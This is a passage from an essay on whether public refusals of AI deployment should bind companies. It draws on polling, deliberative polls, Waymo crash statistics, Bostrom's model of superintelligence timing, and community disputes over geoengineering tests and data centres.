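Polls suggest that many Americans agree with them. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The same firm had surveyed 2,000 adults a year earlier for the Future of Life Institute, which reported that two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely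 to do humanity significant harm without proper safeguards. The institute has a cause to promote, but firms it didn't hire have also found majorities against superintelligence. This opposition is the closest American opinion comes to a general refusal.

A strike can be a much clearer refusal than a petition. HIIG's *AI resistance* (2025) describes the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which lasted 148 days. Pay was a large part of the dispute, but the writers also refused to let studios use AI to write or rewrite scripts. They knew the work, made a specific demand of the companies that could grant it, and gave up months of income for it. The contract they won lets a writer use AI if the studio agrees, so they did not refuse it altogether.

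### Is using AI a form of consent?

More than a billion people use AI, and its makers can fairly say that what people do is better evidence than what they tell pollsters. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 percent of American adults have used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. Some of these users must also have said they would press the button.

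These figures count against any claim that the public rejects AI outright. Most people who use chatbots for work or fun do so by choice. But people can use a tool without accepting everything its makers plan to do. A student who uses a chatbot to check her essay has not agreed to the development of superintelligence. The Rutgers researchers found that people were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves. According to Quinnipiac University (2026), 51 percent use AI for research, but only 21 percent trust its information most or almost all of the time.

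John Locke held that a man who travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that we might as well say that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, even though he can leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume thought that staying shows consent only if leaving is a real option.

People can still opt out of AI, but doing so is getting harder. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, compares opting out of AI with withdrawing from medical research, where participants learn what a study is for and can usually leave at any time. A smartphone user who turns off location tracking in one app may find that a taxi app needs it. If she gives up the phone, she loses touch with people. An accountant may have no realistic way to refuse AI software if rivals use it to finish the same work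 in half the time.

People can use something they wish didn't exist. In 2023, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much money they would need to leave TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if everyone else stayed, but students would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their university leave, themselves included. They used TikTok partly because other students did. Nobody has shown that this is true of AI on the same scale, but it would explain how someone can use a chatbot every day and sincerely want AI to slow down.

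A user can't consent for anyone else. If a billion people use AI, about seven billion don't, and some of them will lose work to it, live beside a data centre or have software sift their job applications. Use is good evidence of consent when people can choose a service on its own and easily leave it, as when a passenger picks a driverless taxi although a human driver is waiting at the same price. It is poor evidence when people would suffer for not using the service, and no evidence about people who never used it.

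### Do voters know enough for their no to bind?

Even a clear refusal may come from people who don't know what they are refusing. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March how much they knew about AI, 14 percent said a great deal and 31 percent a good amount, while 53 percent said just some or hardly anything. People also answer questions about things they know nothing about. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked about an invented "Public Affairs Act", and around a third of respondents gave an opinion on it.

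The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks ignorance of this kind undermines a majority's authority. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he imagines a jury that convicts a man without paying attention to the evidence. The man would have a strong complaint, because the jurors used their power over him incompetently. Brennan thinks people have the same complaint against an ignorant electorate, whose decisions also bind those who voted the other way. A patient's uninformed refusal can still bind her doctor, but that rule is hard to extend to a town, because a town's refusal also deprives the residents who wanted what was refused.

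The economist Bryan Caplan adds that voters' mistakes don't cancel out. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter can believe what he finds comfortable without being worse off for it. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Caplan compared the public's answers to a 1996 survey with those of economists. The public was more pessimistic about the economy and much more likely to blame technology for displacing workers. Caplan calls one of these errors "make-work bias", a tendency to value jobs for their own sake and underestimate the gains from saving labour.

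The 65 percent who oppose a world without work may not have made any mistake about economics, though Caplan could cite them as an example of one. An earlier Blue Rose survey asked 12,000 Americans about a future in which machines do nearly all paid work. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Ramamurti reports strong support among them for the idea that jobs provide dignity and purpose. More of them wanted the government to guarantee jobs than to provide a basic income. A man can believe that machines would make everyone richer and still want to be needed. Economists' greater knowledge of productivity doesn't mean they know better than he does what he wants from his life.

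Pew reported in 2025 that 56 percent of AI experts, but only 17 percent of the public, expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years. This is the kind of gap Caplan has in mind, although people who have built careers in AI aren't neutral judges of it. There is no similar gap over how fast to develop AI. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, though he considers present models low-risk. A voter who has the same fear may be wrong, but knowing less than Hubinger wouldn't explain her mistake.

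People can also accept AI because they don't understand it. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in 2025 that people who understood AI less were more willing to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. If ignorance is a reason to discount refusal, it should also be a reason to discount enthusiasm, and then the public has given deployers no mandate either to deploy AI or to hold back.

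Brennan's argument therefore does more to weaken the town's authority than to establish the company's. His standard applies to whoever exercises power, and a company with money at stake is not obviously a competent and impartial judge. Brennan himself wanted to give informed voters more weight, not to hand decisions to businesses.

### What people conclude after a briefing

Researchers can find out what people would think if they knew more. In a *citizens' assembly* or *citizens' jury*, a group chosen to resemble the population questions experts for several days and then makes recommendations. In a *deliberative poll*, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups, and then answer the survey again.

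In 2019, 36 people on two English juries spent five days considering whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. After hearing the evidence, the jurors mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy in hiring and criminal justice. Surveys, by contrast, often suggest that people want explanations everywhere.

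In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked 50 members of the public to consider facial recognition and similar technologies. After hearing from police, campaigners and developers, the participants asked for stronger laws, an independent regulator and minimum standards that a system must meet before anyone uses it. These recommendations amount to a presumption against deployment, with conditions for lifting it.

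Stanford researchers ran a much larger deliberative poll in 2023, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After deliberating, more participants than before thought AI was having a positive effect, and most were willing to let chatbots behave like humans as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. Meta paid for the poll and chose its subject, how chatbots should behave, so participants couldn't conclude that Meta shouldn't build them.

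More information doesn't always make people friendlier to a technology. In 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate on genetically modified crops that included small groups of ordinary people who met, spent two weeks looking into the subject and met again. They became more willing to accept some benefits, especially in medicine, but more doubtful overall.

The AI exercises suggest that people who are briefed tend to move from general unease to a list of conditions. Some of the 58 percent who would press the button would therefore probably settle for less after a few days with the evidence. The exercises don't show that they would drop their objection to a world without work or to superintelligence, because participants weren't asked about either. A deliberative poll on whether to build superintelligence, funded by someone with no stake in the answer, would be more informative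 than another dozen surveys.

### Who supplies the facts

The quality of a briefing depends on who writes it, and the deployer usually has most of the facts. The taxi company in the imagined town knows its own crash record better than the council does. Data centre developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, and the sociologist Eric Bonds found that most of the Virginia local governments he examined had signed them. Residents there could not learn basic facts about a project, such as how much water it would need, until the decision was nearly made. A company that had kept those facts secret could not reasonably complain afterwards that the voters were uninformed. California's Supreme Court took a similar view of the doctor who never told Rena Truman what a smear test was for.

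Opponents of AI mislead people too. ITIF criticises Blue Rose for testing a political advertisement with the claim that AI was projected to eliminate 75 percent of American jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis. If an advertisement like that decided a town's vote, the refusal would be seriously flawed, and the deployer would be entitled to point that out.

A deployer can always find something the voters didn't know. Voters who have read the safety figures may not have read the method behind them, and those who have read both may not have tried the product. An expert made the same kind of argument about rehabilitation in Ms B's case, and the judge rejected it. This argument is even easier to make about AI because the systems change every few months, so a company can say that any refusal concerned an earlier model.

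A fair standard must be one that voters could meet. Before the vote, the deployer and the council could agree on which facts matter most and have someone independent check them. Afterwards, they could ask a sample of voters on both sides what they believed. If the yes-voters were as confused as the no-voters, the deployer could hardly cite confusion as a reason to discount only the no votes. A patient can refuse a drug without understanding pharmacology, so the test should cover only the main facts.

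If the refusal fails even this modest test, the natural remedy is to correct the mistake and ask again. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in June 2008 and accepted it in October 2009. Surveys after the first vote found that many people had voted no because they didn't understand the treaty, and EU leaders gave Ireland guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion before the second. Critics still complained that Ireland had to keep voting until it gave the right answer. Their case would have been much stronger if nothing had changed between the votes, or if a second no had led to a third vote. If most of the 12,000 people who rejected the taxis thought the vehicles crashed more often than human drivers, the council could post a corrected leaflet and hold another referendum. If the town refused again, the company could no longer attribute the refusal to ignorance.

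## Can the benefits lost by waiting outweigh a refusal?

A second referendum takes months. If driverless taxis are safer than human drivers, some people will get hurt on the town's roads in the meantime who otherwise wouldn't have. Refusing anything beneficial involves a loss of this kind, but for most uses of AI nobody has measured it. Driverless cars are an exception, because they have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their safety with that of human drivers.

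### How much safer the cars are

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metro areas. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77). That is about 841 fewer crashes. It also reports 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

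Waymo counts the injury crashes that involved its cars, whoever was at fault, using reports that federal rules require it to file. It compares them with police records of human crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the human figure to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

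Waymo sells taxi rides, so it has a financial interest in these numbers. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of hundreds of crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer with injuries.

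The two injury figures are very close, although the methods differ. But the second is based on only 14 injury crashes. Another seven crashes were of unknown severity, and if all of them had injured someone, the reduction would be about 72 percent. The cars had no fatal crashes, which means little, because human drivers would have had only about one over that distance. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so fewer people were at risk. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage, and two of them had previously written a checklist for such studies with Waymo employees.

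IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying the cars were safer "on a limited scale". That seems right to me, because the evidence is strong for Waymo's cars on city streets but much weaker for other companies and other roads.

### Who has resisted them

Most local resistance has been about issues other than the injury rate. In Minneapolis it was partly about drivers' jobs, and in San Diego it was about local control. In San Francisco, people protested after Waymo cars hit animals. City supervisor Jackie Fielder then urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on driverless cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

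San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 that driverless cars were getting in the way of its crews, but that August a state regulator let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for rides around the clock. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, backed a California bill to require a human safety operator in heavy driverless trucks. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

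In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, calling its service there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and that another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped freeway rides in every market, its second halt of the year.

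A regulator ordered this halt without asking residents whether they wanted driverless cars, so it wasn't a public refusal. The department acted on evidence of a particular fault, and the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects it, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The comparison behind the 82 percent figure leaves out freeways, so the ban doesn't contradict the figure, and Waymo couldn't use it to defend its freeway service.

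### What a two-year refusal costs

The company told the imagined town that its taxis would prevent about twenty injuries a year. That number depends on how many crashes the town has, how much of the driving the taxis would replace, and how much less often they crash. Suppose the town has 100 injury crashes a year, the taxis replace 10 percent of the driving, and they crash 80 percent less. They would prevent 100 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 8 crashes a year, so refusing them for two years would allow 16 crashes that the taxis would have prevented. If each crash injures one person, the company would have to assume that its taxis replace 25 percent of the driving to get twenty.

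Other inputs give quite different answers:

| Change to the example | Crashes prevented per year | Cost of a two-year refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 16 |
| Taxis crash 65 percent less, Waymo's figure for Los Angeles | 6.5 | 13 |
| Taxis replace half of the driving | 40 | 80 |
| Half of the taxis' miles are extra traffic | 3 | 6 |
| Each crash involves 1.8 vehicles, the American average | 14 | 29 |

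Driverless taxis can add traffic because they drive empty between passengers and may attract people who would have taken the bus. If only half of their miles replace human driving, they prevent five crashes by human drivers a year and add two of their own. If less than a fifth do, the roads become more dangerous. The last row of the table favours the taxis because most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so a taxi that avoids a collision also spares the other driver a crash.

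The taxis would also take time to catch on. If they replaced 2 percent of the driving in their first year and 6 percent in their second, a two-year refusal would lead to only about six extra crashes during those years. But if the town then had the same slow start two years late, the total would eventually reach 16.

Most of the sixteen crashes would be minor. Going by the human crash records that Waymo and the IIHS researchers used, about one would seriously injure or kill someone, and there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would be fatal.

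If each crash injured one resident and the risk were the same for everyone, about four of the sixteen people would have voted no, three would have voted yes and nine would not have voted.

### The argument from delay

Supporters of the taxis can argue that these sixteen people matter as much as anyone a taxi might hit. Waiting may feel neutral only because people are used to human drivers. The head of GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

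Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made an early version of this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled road deaths under rules that allowed driverless cars once they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average driver. The 10 percent rule saved more lives in the long term under every combination of conditions they explored, and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

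In the example town, taxis that were only 10 percent safer would prevent one crash a year. The United States had about 35,000 road deaths in 2015, so the same improvement on a tenth of the country's driving would save about 350 lives a year.

Kalra and Groves had no driving record like Waymo's. RAND said in its press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), that proving the cars safe by road testing before deployment would take decades or longer. Waymo gathered much of its evidence by deploying in cities that allowed it. If every city had required proof first, there would be no proof today. On city streets, Waymo's cars now seem to clear even the 75 percent bar, at least for injuries. A town that refuses them today therefore can't say it is only waiting for cars that meet that bar.

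The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises their life expectancy when

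(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

These limits are the points where expected lifespan breaks even, and Bostrom doesn't recommend taking a 97 percent risk. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Waiting also gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting reduces it by two percentage points. But in Bostrom's model about 2.5 percent of people die that year, each losing an 80 percent chance of a much longer life, so the two effects nearly cancel out. The best delay in this case is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is a little over nine years.

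More complex versions of the model account for people's dislike of risk and for faster progress on safety once researchers have the finished system to test. In these versions, the best policy is often to pause for a few months or years at that point, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but critics worry about how people will use it. A commenter in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum discussion, expected readers to quote the surgery metaphor as a general case for speed. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and finds such a rush "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

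The calculation also counts only people already alive, and extinction is a much greater loss if future generations count too. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors should accept more risk.

### When the deployer supplies the numbers

A town has good reason to distrust an estimate from a company that wants to sell it something. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and federal regulators later found that Cruise had not fully reported the crash. A town that relied on Cruise's account could have been badly misled.

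The best answer is to have someone outside the company check its figures. Waymo's city figures have held up well so far, so a town can't reasonably dismiss them just because they come from Waymo. But Teoh and colleagues could study only Waymo's crash rate, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage. The researchers want regulators to require monthly mileage reports for each location. Until then, a company that keeps its mileage secret shouldn't expect a town to give much weight to its claims about the benefits lost by waiting.

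Nobody can check the figures for superintelligence in this way, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. Bostrom's model assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which gives the right average lifespan but overstates deaths in the near future. A toll of 170,000 people a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, a share that would rise slowly as people alive today grew older. Putting 0.8 percent into the same formula, with a starting risk of 20 percent, raises the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. The starting risk is even harder to estimate, because the safety tests that Bostrom imagines usually couldn't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

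### People who lose from an average gain

The taxis would prevent ten crashes a year that human drivers would have had and cause two of their own, for a net reduction of eight. Those two might hurt people who would otherwise have been fine. A whole group could also end up worse off, though cyclists seem likely to gain. In its larger and more recent data, Waymo counts nine crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. The IIHS researchers found a slightly higher rate of crashes with cyclists for Waymo than for human drivers, but Waymo had only three such crashes in their data.

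Taxi drivers lose more clearly from driverless taxis, but refusing them also harms the people injured in crashes the taxis would have prevented. The company can compensate drivers for lost jobs, but money can't fully make up for a spinal injury. If the company compensates the drivers properly, their losses are a much weaker reason to refuse.

Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from launching superintelligence quickly, while people who are young and comfortable have less to lose by waiting for a safer launch. A healthy 25-year-old who votes for a ten-year delay will probably live to see the end of it, but an 85-year-old probably won't. The 25-year-old would also lose far more if the launch killed everyone. Averaging the effects across the population therefore obscures the losses some people would suffer from haste and others from delay.

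### What can be undone

A town can usually reverse its refusal by voting again, but it can't reverse every deployment. When people are unsure, they have some reason to choose the option they can reverse. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about Nancy Cruzan's feeding tube.

This is a poor argument against driverless taxis, because a town can also remove them later. California took Waymo off its freeways by changing a permit. Some effects would outlast the taxis, since drivers who had found other work might not come back. But a one-year trial would leave most of the town's options open.

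The harm of waiting is also irreversible for anyone who dies in the meantime. A pedestrian killed in the second year of the refusal gains nothing if the town changes its mind in the third. A pause can also become permanent without anyone choosing it. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer a little more delay, and the Navajo Nation's moratorium on genetic research shows how long a pause can last.

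For taxis, both choices are fairly easy to reverse but the injuries are not, which favours at least a trial. For superintelligence, people could die under either choice, but survivors could correct a mistaken delay, while a launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to correct it. I think the public therefore has good reason to be more cautious than a calculation of life expectancy suggests, though that would be little comfort to someone who is dying now.

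Going ahead too early can also cause delay. According to Teoh and colleagues, a crash involving Cruise and an earlier one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. If a company overrode a town's refusal and then hurt someone, the backlash might delay deployment longer than the refusal would have.

### What the count leaves out

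Residents may care about things that crash counts don't measure, such as steady work, a say over their own streets, or having a person to hold responsible when something goes wrong. It is normal to accept some danger for the sake of other goods. A town that sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour instead of 20 accepts more injuries in return for quicker journeys, and few people think an outside company should be able to overrule it.

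Values like these can count for very little in Bostrom's model, where people can rate life after superintelligence against life now. Someone who doesn't want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI might rate it half as good. But because the model compares 1,400 years of that life with 40 years of life now, launching would still be the better choice at any risk below about 94 percent. Never launching would be better only if she rated a year of that life at less than a thirty-fifth of a year now. If she objects to losing control at all, multiplying years by quality doesn't really capture her objection.

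The surgery comparison also leaves out the patient's right to refuse. Bostrom's heart patient can refuse the operation even if it would raise his life expectancy, as Ms B could refuse her ventilator. Launching superintelligence would be more like operating on everybody at once, so nobody could accept or refuse it just for themselves.

A value left out of the count doesn't automatically outweigh the lives in it. The residents should know the number when they weigh the two. If the leaflet had said that keeping human drivers would probably mean eight more injury crashes a year, and most voters still preferred human drivers, the company couldn't say that they had ignored the crashes. They would have answered the argument from delay as it applies to their own safety, but not as it applies to a child who gets hurt and never had a vote.

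### What would defeat a presumption

If the town's refusal counts as a presumption against deployment, the benefit has to be large, well supported and widely shared before anyone may override the refusal.

To be large enough, the benefit should prevent deaths or serious injuries and clearly outweigh the worst that the project does to the people who refused. The town should also lack another reasonable way to get the same benefit. By this standard, I don't think preventing eight crashes a year is enough. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human safety bar "way too low", and a town could probably prevent several crashes a year by raising it with lower speed limits and better junctions. Taxis that replaced half of the driving would prevent forty crashes a year, or eighty over two years, of which about five would be serious and one might be fatal. Few other measures could match that, and the benefit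 would probably be large enough.

A benefit is certain enough to outweigh a refusal only if independent evidence from similar conditions supports it and it holds under pessimistic assumptions. Waymo's record on city streets comes close, but it would still have to be shown that the taxis would replace driving in this town and not just add to it. The evidence for Waymo's freeway service doesn't meet this standard, and neither does any current estimate of what superintelligence would do. The standard can be lower for a short trial that the town can stop, and should be much higher for something irreversible.

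To be shared widely enough, the benefit should reach most of the people who bear the risk, including most of those who refused. Anyone left much worse off should also be compensated. Safer roads would benefit nearly everyone who uses them, but the company would have to pay the drivers who lost their jobs.

No benefit is large enough to override a true veto. If saving a thousand lives could override a refusal, that refusal was only a strong presumption against deployment. The size of the benefit matters earlier, when people decide whether a refusal should be a veto. A public veto over superintelligence would hold even if everyone knew that a launch would be safe and could prevent most of the world's 170,000 deaths a day. Someone who would allow the launch in that case supports a presumption rather than a veto.

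## What does a company owe a public that says no?

Suppose the imagined town's referendum was only advisory and the state lets driverless taxis operate anywhere. The company could lawfully start its service the next morning, even though 12,000 of the 21,000 people who voted had refused it. Many refusals of AI are also not legally binding. Whether the company should hold back depends partly on whether it owes people anything beyond obeying the law.

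### Is obeying the law enough?

The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that executives who give up profit for a social cause are spending other people's money on a purpose no voter chose. Legislatures exist to turn people's objections into rules, and an executive who invents extra rules is doing a legislator's job without having been elected. If the taxi company treated the advisory vote as binding, it would give the town a power the state had withheld. The 9,000 people who voted yes would also lose a service the law allowed.

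AI executives have said similar things about their own authority. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended a plan to allow erotica for adults by writing that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". A month later, a CBS interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, and called for regulation. An executive nobody elected also has no mandate to impose a system on people who have refused it.

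Friedman himself expected companies to follow "ethical custom" as well as the law. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which go further, companies should respect human rights even where national law doesn't require them to. That standard would have covered the herders at Fosen, but it doesn't clearly cover a town that dislikes driverless taxis.

A more general problem is that the legal view assumes a legislature has had a fair chance to act. Companies spend heavily to influence whether it acts. In 2025 lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta reportedly pressed Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many state AI rules and favours a single national standard, started that August with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.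 Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own funds. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

A defender of the legal view can point out that companies on both sides took their case to voters and legislators, who still made the decisions. The Senate, for example, rejected the ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1. Lobbying that keeps facts from the public is harder to defend. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) describes how technology companies won provisions in EU law that keep communities from finding out how much energy and water individual data centres near them use. Residents can hardly give an informed refusal without those figures.

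A company can reasonably answer a public's refusal by citing the law when a legislature has heard the objection and decided against it. This would apply to a driverless taxi company if the state had debated letting towns vote on the taxis and rejected the idea. But the company would still owe an objecting town its own answer if the state had never considered local votes, or had dropped the idea after the company paid for a campaign.

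### The balloon that never flew

In 2021 Harvard researchers were legally able to go ahead with an experiment called SCoPEx, but they met a refusal. The experiment was meant to show how reflective particles behave about 20 kilometres up. A balloon would release a small amount of material such as calcium carbonate and then measure the plume. The results would be relevant to *solar geoengineering*, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported that the first flight, planned for that June near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment.

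Kiruna is in the homeland of the Sámi, and nobody from the project had consulted them. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), the Saami Council, which represents Sámi organisations, learned of the flight in February 2021 from campaigners against geoengineering. In its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*, the council warned of "catastrophic consequences" from the technology and complained that nobody had asked the Sámi or Swedish society. It also objected that nearly everyone on Harvard's advisory committee lived in the United States. It wanted no such research until there was full global consensus.

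At the end of March the committee recommended that the project hear from people in Sweden first, and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, called off the flight. The Harvard Crimson reported that the committee planned a "listening-based engagement activity" and expected a delay until 2022. The balloon never flew. According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, the team had suspended its work by August 2023, and Harvard announced the end of the experiment in March 2024. Frank Keutsch, the lead researcher, said it was "time to focus on other innovative research avenues", according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. The refusal stopped the flight, but it may have been only one of several reasons the project ended.

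The equipment test would have put almost no burden on reindeer herders, but the Sámi were refusing what the research might lead to. A draft of the committee's engagement plan held that a research project shouldn't be held responsible for later deployment, and the Saami Council disagreed. It had a practical reason to object early because, as *Dimming the midnight sun?* notes, Indigenous peoples have found that developers rarely stop once they have spent a lot of money.

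That justifies a hearing and a pause, but the demand for a global consensus is much harder to support. It would give every group in the world a veto over research that people in hotter and poorer countries might want. Larsson Blind, the council's vice-president, said its first reaction had been "instinctive" and that it had not known about solar geoengineering before. The researchers had little reason to hold that against the council, since they had not told it anything.

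When Harvard stopped its balloon experiment, it gave up measurements that might have helped show whether solar geoengineering is safe. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades of papers, nobody can say whether the world could ever use the technology responsibly. The loss was probably modest, because one small balloon wouldn't have settled that question and Harvard still studies the subject in other ways.

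The committee also produced a method for dealing with communities, which *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, 2024) later built on. Under this method, researchers should start as early as possible, involve social scientists, avoid guessing what local people will worry about, and plan how to respond. Talati, who co-chaired the committee, thinks Harvard created the committee too late, when the experiment was already designed and expected to take place in the United States.

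People who are asked first sometimes consent. Australian researchers who tested cloud brightening near the Great Barrier Reef got the consent of the local Manduburra organisation, which sent an observer. Earlier consultation might not have won over the Saami Council, which now says solar geoengineering is no part of its "chosen future", but Harvard would have learned of any objection before it booked a launch.

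### A township that said no to a data centre

Developers of data centres have more money at stake than Harvard did, and some have fought refusals in court. In September 2025 the elected board of Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for a very large data centre. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled in October and let the project go ahead. Related Digital agreed to limit water use and noise and to pay about $14 million for fire services, farmland and community projects. Later that month OpenAI and Oracle announced that the site would be part of Stargate, their network of AI data centres.

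The developer can say that it used a legal right and that the board, which represents the residents, eventually agreed. Laws against exclusionary zoning also have a good purpose, since they stop well-off towns from shutting out things like cheap flats. Whether the board agreed freely depends on how strong the lawsuit was. If the township would have lost, the developer was only threatening to claim what the law already gave it. If the claim was weak and the township settled because it couldn't afford lawyers, the developer overcame the township's refusal by threatening it with serious loss.

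In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a proposed data centre known as Project Blue. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, kept the site, which was on county land outside the city, and switched to air cooling so that it no longer needed the city's water. This answered one of the main objections, but it also took the decision away from the council that had refused. The project still had some democratic support, because the county's supervisors had already voted 3 to 2 to approve the sale and rezoning of the land.

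In October 2025, Microsoft dropped a plan for 244 acres in Caledonia, Wisconsin, citing community feedback, and said it would look for another site in the area. It was already building a large campus in neighbouring Mount Pleasant, so it lost fairly little by leaving Caledonia. Related Digital would probably have found it much harder to withdraw from Saline Township. A developer can more easily honour a refusal if it asks residents before committing to a site.

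### "If we don't, someone else will"

Companies often say that respecting a refusal would achieve nothing because a rival would deploy anyway. Gernot Wagner, who used to run Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, said something similar when the university ended its planned SCoPEx experiment. In Temple's *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*, he warned that when responsible researchers stop, they leave "ample room for irresponsible actors".

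Others carried on. MIT Technology Review reported that in 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking anyone's permission. Stardust, a company founded in 2023, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles, and a British government agency is spending £56.8 million on research into cooling the climate (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). More than 250 people attended a summit on the subject in Iceland in October 2026 (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026).

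But that doesn't mean Harvard should have flown its balloon. Nothing suggests that a flight in Sweden would have kept Make Sunsets out of Mexico. The danger from rogue operators may also be smaller than Wagner feared. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue operators are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature, although the institute is part of Harvard and so has a stake in the question.

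The argument works only if a rival is likely to come, would do more harm, and would stay away if the first company went ahead. Suppose the taxi company's cars would cause two crashes a year in the town, and a careless rival's cars would cause four. If only one company can operate there, the company's entry reduces the expected number of taxi crashes if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to come. If both can operate, the company's entry adds two crashes to the rival's four. If the town's refusal binds every company, the rival can't come either.

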